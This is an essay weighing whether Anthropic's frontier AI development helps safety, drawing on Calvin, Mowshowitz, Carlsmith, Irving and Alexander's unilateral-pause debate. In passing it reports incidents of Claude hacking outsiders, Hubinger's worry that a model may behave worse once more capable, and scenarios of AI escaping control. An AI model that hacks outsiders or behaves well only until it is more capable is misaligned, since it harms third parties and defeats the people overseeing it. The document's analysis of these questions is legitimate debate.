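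The reader also estimated what a freeze on computing power might achieve. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and that better methods add about a threefold gain, for roughly 13.5-fold progress a year in total. If governments capped the largest run at today's size, only the threefold gain would remain. One year's progress at the current rate would then take about 2.4 years, and AI that was five years away would be about twelve years away. The delay could be shorter, since AI is speeding up the search for better methods, or longer, since researchers also need chips to test them. A sceptic replied that developers could learn to hide their work by spreading it over many sites, and didn't expect a slowdown that began now to hold for more than five to ten years, though even five would be a substantial delay.

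Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay was good for readers new to the subject and weakest where it criticised people more worried than Amodei. Amodei had told readers to "avoid doomerism" and blamed the backlash against AI safety partly on alarmists with a "quasi-religious" tone, while Mowshowitz blamed a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. Mowshowitz agreed that rules should nearly always be as "surgical" as possible, provided they still work, but complained that Anthropic had used this argument against SB 1047, which he thought was already remarkably surgical. Another critic, Harlan Stewart, objected that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof by asking for strong evidence of danger before he would change course. Stewart argued that someone who builds a technology that might destroy the world should have to show that it won't.

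Amodei thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would one day be justified, if the evidence of imminent danger became stronger. By September he had decided that the pace was too fast.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

If slowing down is impossible, Anthropic's main contribution has to be making its rivals more careful. Amodei's theory starts with Anthropic publicly adopting a safety practice while still selling competitive models, which shows rivals that they can adopt it and stay competitive too. Customers, regulators and job applicants then start asking the other companies why they don't do the same. Staff at those companies who already wanted the practice can point to Anthropic when they argue with their managers. Amodei said in the Big Technology interview that this happened with scaling policies. Once most of the industry has adopted the practice,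 a legislature can make it compulsory, and no one can plausibly call it unworkable.

Customers are the most dependable source of pressure when safety also makes a product better. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) notes that Anthropic's work on preventing catastrophes has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which large companies will pay for. He calls Amodei's essay partly a marketing message for that reason, though he doesn't doubt that Amodei means it. Rivals would probably have copied such improvements anyway. The theory is most needed for precautions that protect the public but don't benefit the buyer, and pressure for those has to come from governments, staff or conscience.

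When Anthropic succeeds at the frontier, rivals see its models and revenue as well as its safety practices, and may copy its speed. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumour about a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. The race to the top can do more good than harm only if rivals learn more from Anthropic's caution than from its progress.

### What rivals have copied

Scaling policies are the best example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies promised to test for dangerous capabilities and to link the results to safeguards. But others also influenced these policies. Anthropic had taken the idea from Paul Christiano's non-profit, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish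 their safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

The copied policies were not very binding. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic gave up its own promise to stop, citing competitors. By then each company could point to the others as a reason to relax its commitments, the reverse of a race to the top. Still, California's SB 53 was easier to pass because the companies were already writing the kind of safety framework it requires, though the law leaves them free to rewrite their own.

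When OpenAI followed Anthropic's example in 2023, Anthropic's best model was Claude 2, which was substantially weaker than GPT-4. The clearest success of the race to the top therefore came while Anthropic was behind. Anthropic may need to be close enough for rivals to take it seriously, but this episode doesn't support the idea that it has to be in front.

Anthropic also says that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Anthropic described the method in 2022 and published Claude's principles the following year. In May 2024, OpenAI published a document on how its own models should behave. Amodei hopes that companies will compete to write better documents of this kind. The method also lets a company pay fewer people to rate answers, so its spread is weak evidence that companies felt pressure to be safer.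 Nothing obliges a company to keep its principles or to train a model that follows them.

Filters against biological weapons are a harder test of the race to the top, because they cost money and annoy legitimate users. Amodei wrote in the January essay that they accounted for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some Claude models. Some other companies had adopted filters and some had not. He worried about a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is safer if all the companies keep their filters but each can save money by dropping its own. The race to the top stops working in that situation. In October he added that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's filters as a selling point for their own products, so customers were pushing companies towards weaker filters.

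It is too early to judge embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic and came away with findings that contradicted the company's own report. If rivals accept similar visits, the public will learn things it could not learn from the companies' own documents. But Anthropic could decide what METR published about its research, and a rival that copied the arrangement would have the same power unless a law prevented it.

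### Nathan Calvin's nine items

Calvin is chief strategy officer of Encode, the advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic's leaked bill. After Anthropic defended the bill, he wrote on 19 October 2026 that its response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. He asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied on X two days later, and the post had more than 800,000 views by the afternoon, according to Constantin. Mowshowitz sorts the answers into three groups.

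| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips<br>2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power<br>3. Claude leading 26 per cent of AI development tasks<br>4. Massive use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, begun before the call for a slower pace |
| 5. Dropping the unilateral promise to slow or stop<br>6. Being the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on models used internally | Changes that Anthropic needed for flexibility |
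| 7. Telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration, not "misaligned goals"<br>8. Saying that "you can't do safety from second place"<br>9. Circulating a draft bill that would override many state laws and make it very hard to block a model | All three "could have been handled better" |

Amodei thanked Calvin for the criticism and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face it almost daily. He took responsibility for the last three items. By then Anthropic had withdrawn what it told Congress about the hacking and had promised to revise the bill. Mowshowitz got the impression that Amodei didn't see a few errors of this kind as a serious failing, since a company that never made any would be too cautious.

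He then gave nine examples of his own, all from the past year, of things that had been good for safety and bad for business:

- Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was "politically perilous". Amodei said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put very strict biological safeguards on its models. Amodei said that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons, and that biologists joke about how much the filters refuse.
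- It delayed the general release of Mythos.
- Amodei published his June essay calling for binding rules.
- The company fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models.
- It supported controls on exporting chips to China.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published long reports on its models and their risks.
- It gave 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

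Amodei said these "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agreed they had been expensive, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

The list is a weaker answer to the charge of acceleration than it looks. Calvin's first four items are about how fast Anthropic is going. Most of Amodei's are about misuse, openness or politics, and a company could do all of that while doubling the pace of AI development. Chip controls may slow China but not Anthropic. The exception is the delay to Mythos. The company had models of that class in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had better safeguards. Amodei thought that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay gave defenders four months to fix their software and rivals four months less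 to study or fear the finished product, though Anthropic still had the model for its own research.

In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Its developer doesn't depend on the American customers and regulators who are supposed to pressure companies to follow Anthropic's example.

Amodei disagreed with Calvin mainly about strategy. He wrote that a company at the frontier is far better able to drive a race to the top, and that he had learned this repeatedly. He had just conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remark about second place better, but he seems to have meant its wording or timing, since he was still defending the belief behind it. Much of Calvin's list follows from that belief. A company that thinks its good influence depends on being at the frontier will want more chips, more computing power and faster research,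 and will see each as a contribution to safety.

### The question about extinction

Amodei gave CBS News an interview days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and five weeks before the exchange with Calvin. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), broadcast on 13 September, he told Jo Ling Kent that the exponential rate of progress was a warning sign and that "we need to slow down", though in January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. He also said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

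Anderson Cooper also interviewed him that month and asked, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" The wording came from a public argument at the time. In a post that PBS NewsHour read out, Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger had confirmed that he and his colleagues believed this.

Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res, says Amodei changed the subject. Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". He cites this as an example of Anthropic's leaders playing down in public what they believe.

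The complaint is fair, although Soares wants frontier development to stop and chose his examples to make a case, and Amodei's remark about Coxon had some basis, since Coxon had been harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's. Cooper had asked a yes-or-no question, and the head of Anthropic's alignment work had publicly answered it with a figure of more than 10 per cent. Amodei's estimate in 2023 had been 10 to 25 per cent, for a broader range of catastrophes. He may have become more optimistic since, or he may think 10 per cent is not all that high. Few viewers would guess that the phrase could mean a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying.

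The answer matters for the pace of AI because Amodei's main excuse for not slowing down sooner was that politicians and investors would not allow it. They have little reason to change their minds if the industry's best-known advocate of caution tells them the danger is small. In January, Amodei had written that the people who know the technology best should begin by simply telling the truth about humanity's situation.

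## Is being the most careful frontier company a sufficient answer?

Anthropic could be the most careful company at the frontier and still be wrong to be there. To turn its carefulness into a defence, its supporters need three premises:

- Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
- A catastrophe is less likely with a more careful developer at the front.
- Anthropic makes AI arrive only a little sooner, so the lost time does less harm than the company's care does good.

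If all three hold, Anthropic is the least bad option. The argument doesn't show that anyone should build such a technology, and some people who accept the argument think nobody should.

### If a premise fails

The first premise fails if governments could stop powerful AI or delay it for many years. Anthropic would then have to compare itself with no developer at all, instead of a less careful one, and show that the technology's benefits justify a risk of extinction. Amodei seems willing to argue that too. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage from late November in which he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

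David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed the first premise before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said developers tell themselves that somebody else will build the technology if they don't. He said they want something to defuse the race but generally, and in his view mistakenly, believe nothing can. Companies need enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, and he argued that without these the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. He is right that the race depends on physical supplies, but governments would still have to agree to restrict them.

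The second premise fails if the safety problem is too hard for any company's methods, or if competition forces careful developers to behave like careless ones. In either case, the lost time would bring no benefit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, a careful company that is a few months ahead can make only a modest difference.

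Amodei is more hopeful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the idea that AI will turn out well if everyone involved does their job properly. He complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz had written in October that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. He thought the outlook was grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. He concluded that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

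The third premise can be false even if the other two are true. Anthropic might be safer than its rivals and still do more harm than good, because its presence sped up AI development too much.

### A worked example

Since the third premise is about amounts, it helps to write the argument as a sum. The numbers here are only an illustration, as nobody has measured any of them. The sum gives the net benefit of Anthropic's existence, in percentage points of catastrophic risk avoided:

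**Net benefit = s·d + e − m·c**

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that Anthropic builds the decisive system, the one that settles whether people stay in control | 0.3 |
| d | How much lower the risk is if Anthropic builds that system instead of a rival | 10 points |
| e | How much Anthropic lowers the risk through its good influence on rivals | 1 point |
| m | How many months sooner the system arrives because of Anthropic | 6 |
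| c | How much risk each lost month adds | 0.5 points |

Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, an expected reduction of 3 points. Its influence on rivals lowers the risk by another point, but six lost months raise it by 3, at half a point per month. The net reduction is 1 point, so if the risk would have been 20 per cent without Anthropic, it is 19 per cent with it.

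If Anthropic instead brings the system forward by 12 months, the lost time subtracts 6 points rather than 3, and the result is −2. If the acceleration is still six months but Anthropic is only 3 points safer than its rivals, its chance of building the decisive system adds only 0.9 points, and the result is −1.1.

Smaller changes would also cancel the benefit. With the other starting values unchanged, it disappears if Anthropic speeds up AI by eight months, if its safety advantage is about 6.7 points, or if it has no good influence on rivals. Two people could therefore agree about most of the facts and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

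### The disputed numbers

In a 2023 forum exchange, one critic guessed that Anthropic had sped up AI by three to five months within nine months, mainly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The critic expected the effect to grow, because each release attracts money and talent that speed up the next.

The other person in the exchange thought this confused a product's release date with the date of powerful AI, since existing AI companies had enough money to go at nearly full speed whether or not ChatGPT was out. They also thought a later launch would have delayed politicians' attention. They had been much more worried about founding a careful AI company in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT's release, because another competitor could add less to the boom once it had begun.

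That change of mind shows that the answer can depend on the date. Someone judging whether the Amodeis should have founded Anthropic has to count every month by which it has sped up AI. Someone deciding what it should do now should count only further acceleration, since nobody can recover the months already lost. Founding it could have been a mistake even if keeping it going is right. The reverse is also possible, since a company that uses Claude to automate research may speed up AI more in future than it did in its first years.

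Training bigger models and automating more research can raise Anthropic's chance of building the decisive system, but both also tend to make powerful AI arrive sooner. In the example, raising that chance by ten percentage points cuts risk by 1 point, which offsets two months of acceleration. If Anthropic raised its chance from 30 to 40 per cent but brought powerful AI forward by another three months, the net benefit would fall from 1 point to 0.5, leaving the world slightly less safe than if it had done neither.

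The widest disagreement is about how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors. One forum critic guessed that most AI companies care roughly 10 per cent as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic 15 per cent. The critic thought a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the company still does harm overall by increasing competition. Defenders see a much larger gap, and their estimate depends partly on how hard they think it is to make AI safe.

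In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025), a LessWrong writer describes trying to clarify the issue with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. Both thought it mattered how likely it is that making superintelligence safe will require a pause of more than ten years. The writer put the probability at 15 per cent, and Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5 per cent. The writer suspected that Anthropic's staff have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low, but had found it harder than expected to make an overwhelming case against them.

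Whether the chance of needing a long pause is 5 or 15 per cent hardly changes the worked example. If the problem needs a decade and nobody takes one, it makes little difference which company finishes first, so Anthropic's safety advantage is close to zero. Averaged over both possibilities, the 10-point advantage falls to 9.5 points on Hatfield-Dodds's figure and 8.5 on the writer's. Multiplied by Anthropic's 30 per cent chance of building the system, the two results differ by only 0.3 points. But a 15 per cent chance of needing a long pause is also a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that no careful developer can prevent. That is a strong reason to work for a long pause, and the calculation leaves it out because it only compares a race with Anthropic to one without it.

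How much each lost month matters depends on what people would have done with it. It matters a lot if governments are negotiating limits or researchers are close to a useful method, and much less if everyone is waiting for better models to study.

Anthropic's influence may not be positive. The usual evidence that it is positive is that rivals imitate the company. A defender on LessWrong also argued from spending in 2025, estimating that the world spent $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety. If these rose to $210 billion and $1 billion, capabilities spending would grow by 5 per cent and safety spending tenfold. Someone replied that money does little for research in which each insight depends on an earlier one, and that safety research had yet to produce a breakthrough that all its researchers recognised. The critic who scored the companies on how much they care also saw a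 serious chance that Anthropic is the most harmful of them, because its reputation creates a false sense of security and so prevents good regulation.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the case against Anthropic but went to work there anyway. He is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz funds. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025). He was going to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave, and he thought this might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He also wanted to see at first hand the pressures he had been writing about.

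Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most advanced models and publish the results, show what good practice looks like, support the right regulations and pauses, and raise the alarm credibly. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh what it adds to the race. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that this requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was less sure of his conclusion than he would have liked.

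He then conceded nearly everything else. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and saw a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause this or play an important part in it. He thought no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he could work out was to hope the problem is easy, or else to get weaker AI systems to solve it under intense commercial and political pressure, when people would struggle to check their work. He did not think medical and economic benefits could justify the risk, and the only reason he accepted for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway.

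Carlsmith's defence of the company therefore depends heavily on the first premise. Amodei can also point to the benefits of AI and to his confidence that people can build it safely, but Carlsmith considers neither reason sufficient. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence given what people now know. He supported efforts to prevent this and thought Anthropic should be ready to join them. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

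Carlsmith was also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on it doing good things at great cost to its business, especially a crippling cost. Yet some of the most valuable good deeds on his own list, such as moving most of the company's effort into safety research at the right moment, could be very expensive. If Anthropic did only the ones it could easily afford, its safety advantage in the worked example would be smaller.

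His decision to take the job is a weaker endorsement than it might seem, because he thought doing so could be right even if Anthropic did more harm than good. He compared an institution to a vector, a force pushing in some direction. A new employee usually adds to that force, so joining a harmful institution is usually harmful, but a particular person's work can push the other way. He knew people at more harmful organisations who he thought were doing the right thing.

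One reader found it incredible that Carlsmith's essay, which "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", could end with him taking the job. The reader wanted him to work for an international treaty instead, and said he had ignored the option of opposing the company. This is a little unfair, because Carlsmith had considered the argument that people should restrain AI development from outside. He answered that researchers should also learn how to make the systems safe, since a pause only gives them more time for that work. Another reader thought Carlsmith judged the objections weaker than the first reader did.

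### A lead of less than a month

CA23, writing on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tried to work out Anthropic's strategy from its behaviour instead of its statements. In this account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, and go on to superintelligence. The last step is a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of AI that would end the danger.

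CA23 offered six points in Anthropic's favour before criticising this plan:

- Making humanity lastingly safe is very hard, and few other plans go all the way from here to there.
- The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.
- People today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Its models are obviously less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's.
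- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- It has probably made its competitors adopt some better safety practices.

Anthropic's models are evidence of a real safety advantage, though probably a smaller one than it seems. Evan Hubinger worries that a model that behaves well in ordinary use may still behave badly once it is far more capable. It is also plausible that Anthropic has a good influence on policy and on competitors. But its influence on policy is only as good as the policies it asks for, and the bill it circulated in October was weaker than Anthropic's own framework.

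The points about negligible misalignment and human morality can also count against Anthropic. If AI is easy to control, nobody needs an especially careful company to do it, and the main question is who will hold the power. Supporters would then have to trust Anthropic's people to use that power better than anyone else. If people today are not very moral, that presumably applies to Anthropic's staff too, which the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* would see as the problem.

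CA23's first practical objection is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. Much of the value of a lead is that a company can pause without being overtaken. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of how much AI adds to research labour implies that a month's pause would yield about three months of ordinary research, and moving computing power from training to safety would help further. But this would still be very little for a problem that Lifland thinks will take many years, and alignment researchers may find it harder than other researchers to tell whether an AI's answers are right.

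### Objections that the sum leaves out

Even if the net benefit is positive, the remaining risk may be intolerable. In the worked example, Anthropic reduces the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, but nobody would board an aircraft with a 19 per cent chance of crashing because another airline's risk was 20 per cent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing to 50 would not be enough: "You need to stop the car!" The comparison effectively counters the idea that being less reckless than others is enough. It is less fair to Anthropic's supporters, who think several cars are heading for the edge and that everyone dies if any of them goes over. One driver can't prevent that by braking, though one who accelerates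 to stay in front may make the others speed up.

Each developer can also believe that it is the safest. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded partly out of distrust of other developers. Suppose three companies each use the worked example's starting numbers and conclude that they would do 1 point of good. If only one of them is really safer, the other two have no safety advantage, so they each do 2 points of harm. Together, the three companies make the world 3 points less safe, even though the argument looked sound to each of them.

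Anthropic can reply that it is the safest frontier company, and outsiders have some evidence for that. But a company that wrongly believed it was the safest could make the same argument, and Anthropic's staff are prone to the motivated reasoning that Zarkesh admitted to, so the company's own confidence should count for little.

Critics also object that Anthropic's reputation for safety draws people worried about AI into the race. One forum critic said that dozens of them work on capabilities there. Another thought Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI in this respect, because it gives people who care about extinction the strongest incentives to keep quiet and go along with commercial pressure.

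Carlsmith worried about groupthink, about people becoming unwilling to criticise Anthropic, and about so much of the safety community depending on one company. He acknowledged that joining would make this concentration worse, and listed the concentration among the reasons Anthropic might be harmful on balance. He tried to limit the damage by agreeing with the company beforehand that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and by saying publicly how far he endorsed Anthropic. Most recruits publish nothing similar, so outsiders see only that another worried person has taken the job.

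Some critics think it is wrong to build such a technology whatever rivals do. People don't normally excuse a factory that poisons a river because the next owner would have poisoned it more, and the people whom AI puts at risk have not agreed to the risk. Carlsmith accepted part of this, writing that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. But he distinguished between whether an act has good results and whether it is permissible, and his intuition, which he did not try to prove, was that some people's work at AI companies passes both tests.

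A strict rule against taking part would be easier to defend if it distinguished between kinds of work. The critic who objected to capabilities work at Anthropic did not object in the same way to alignment research there. That distinction could excuse Carlsmith, whose job is to shape how Claude behaves, but not the company as a whole, which needs people to make its models more capable.

Carlsmith also considered a more technical version of the moral objection, close to the one Jaan Tallinn granted about investing. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should follow the rule it would want every developer to follow, and stay out. Some decision theorists think this can be rational even without an agreement, if the other developers reason similarly enough that their choices tend to match. Carlsmith replied that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does.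 Their choices don't depend on that sort of reasoning, so Anthropic can't expect them to stay out because it does.

His reply is reasonable, but it depends on what the other developers are like. Since he wrote it, several leading companies have publicly called for a slower pace. If they mean it, fewer developers would push ahead regardless, and Anthropic has more reason to act as it would want them to.

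### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, writing as So8res on 19 November 2026, left open whether it can be moral to race more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. Either way, he argued, anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

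Soares calls his essay an argument about Anthropic's own ideals, so the company's leaders can't dismiss it just by rejecting his. He argues that if they build a dangerous technology only because others would build it anyway, they should regard the race as a terrible situation and try hard to end it. A company that treats the race as fixed, or finds that it benefits from it, can no longer use that excuse to justify taking part.

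If an international agreement would greatly reduce the risk, a company's small effect on the chances of one can matter as much as its advantage over its rivals. Suppose, in the worked example, that an agreement would reduce the risk by 20 points, and that Anthropic makes it 5 percentage points less likely by telling politicians that it is impossible, or by alarming foreign governments with its progress. That would add 1 point of risk and cancel the whole net benefit. If Anthropic instead made the agreement 5 percentage points more likely, it would double the benefit.

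Anthropic's defenders can say that it is trying, because it has warned the public, supported some regulation and argued for limits on selling chips to China. Carlsmith similarly wrote that several things frontier companies are well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger, help bring about restraint. But Amodei also spent much of 2025 and early 2026 telling large audiences that stopping was impossible.

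Hardly any organisation could meet the standard of "everything in your power" if it were taken literally. A more modest version would still require a lot of Anthropic. Its leaders could publish the terms of an agreement they would sign, put as much political effort into getting one as they put into rules for their own industry, and tell politicians how likely they think extinction is. They could do all of this without first stopping the company's work on building AI.

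## Would it help if Anthropic stopped alone?

Some critics want Anthropic to stop building more capable models now, without waiting for any agreement from governments or rivals. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read by people who worry about AI, attacked this idea in the essay "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Most people in the argument that followed think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about what would happen if one company stopped.

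### Why Alexander opposes it

*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alexander's definition of SURA. Alexander says its supporters believe that a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. They also believe that its worried employees should resign, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors, and that a worried country should heavily restrict AI even if it expects China to carry on. Alexander complains that they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

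He still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that a large share of the good outcomes will come from a fallback, Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

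Stopping alone would damage this fallback, because the company would soon have no lead left to use up, and a worried employee who resigns may be replaced by someone less worried. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless in a race, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

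The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with him in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). Decker argues that companies can afford precautions, such as closer monitoring or delays, only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His argument is stronger against all the leaders pausing than against Anthropic pausing alone, since OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the trailing companies.

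### A pause that can end

On 3 November the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a stronger one:

1. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small-scale research that makes later models better.
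2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing a definition with everyone else. It says it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again.

Irving's version answers Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a continuing race. If nobody follows, the company loses some of its lead but keeps its researchers, its customers and the option of returning to the race.

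How much a pause would slow progress depends on whether the company also stops its small experiments. If it stops only its largest runs, it can keep finding better methods in small experiments, then use them all at once when it resumes. A commenter in an older forum debate, *ai pause will likely backfire*, pointed out that progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but people would have less time to prepare during the dangerous final period. Stopping the small experiments too would reduce this effect but cost the company more.

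Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. Suppose Anthropic promises to stop if OpenAI does, and OpenAI then announces that it has halted its largest training runs but is still improving existing models. Anthropic has to decide whether that counts, whether OpenAI is telling the truth, and what OpenAI will do next, and then give up billions of dollars based on its answers. Irving doubts that companies act on such ambiguous evidence about a competitor, which they wouldn't need to begin an unconditional pause.

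This is a good objection to Anthropic's current scaling policy, whose two promises to delay both depend on evidence about competitors. But Irving's own plan has the same weakness once the company has stopped, because the company must then judge whether others have stopped too. If it wants to resume, it can easily call a partial response a failure. It would need to say in advance how long it will wait and what would count as others joining in, but Anthropic's earlier promise to stop shows how easily a company can rewrite such rules.

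### Who has to prove their case?

Mowshowitz argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop, and you need "a damn good reason" to carry on. He does not generally judge acts by fixed rules instead of results, but he thinks that racing to build such a thing looks evil when judged by such rules.

Under the premise, those who continue must justify doing so. This matters because the evidence about what stopping alone would do is poor. But a good enough reason would justify continuing, and Alexander thinks he has one. Mowshowitz accepts that a large part of humanity's chances depends on the fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback. He expects reasonable forms to help even the fallback a little, though he isn't sure.

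Alexander answered his critics with comparisons, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He wishes nobody had nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace also imagines drug cartels preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens who plan to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace argues that a government that had defeated the cartels would hardly reward the citizens. Another comparison involves an employee whose company moves from safety work to building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

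Pace's Mexican example fits if governments can stop everyone, and Alexander's examples fit better if nobody can. But Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, and a country's nuclear weapons may deter an attack, whereas a company that builds superintelligence first gets no such protection if its own system escapes control.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the fallback is a plan for going faster. In his view, its supporters are saying, however reluctantly, that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good people, and that they should therefore build it first. He cites a principle from Alexander's earlier writing that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, to methods that work equally well for anyone. Racing fails that test because it works just as well for a company that wrongly believes it is the careful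 one.

Amodei rejects the racing part of the fallback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that stays ahead because stopping alone would fail therefore speeds up the field, even though it wants everyone to slow down.

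### How much time would it buy?

If Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, its nearest rival would reach the same point a little later, so the direct delay could be no longer than Anthropic's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 put Anthropic's lead at less than a month. The direct delay would therefore probably be between a few weeks and a few months, or zero if a rival was already ahead.

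The indirect delay could be longer. With one fewer competitor, rivals might spend more time on testing. They would also have one fewer company to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is a strong argument for a national slowdown but a weaker one for Anthropic stopping alone, since Chinese developers could still copy OpenAI's models.

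One forum writer guessed in 2025 that stopping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay powerful AI by five to ten years, because most other developers were following them or pursuing dead ends. That estimate now looks too high, since Chinese models are at most a year behind, unless their developers would slow down a great deal without anyone to follow. But the writer also thought that getting any one of the three companies to stop would be valuable as a step towards stopping them all. Most of the value of one company stopping alone would have to come from making the others more likely to stop.

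If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would presumably lead in its place. The safer people think Anthropic is compared with those two companies, the more this should weigh against stopping.

### Money, influence and staff

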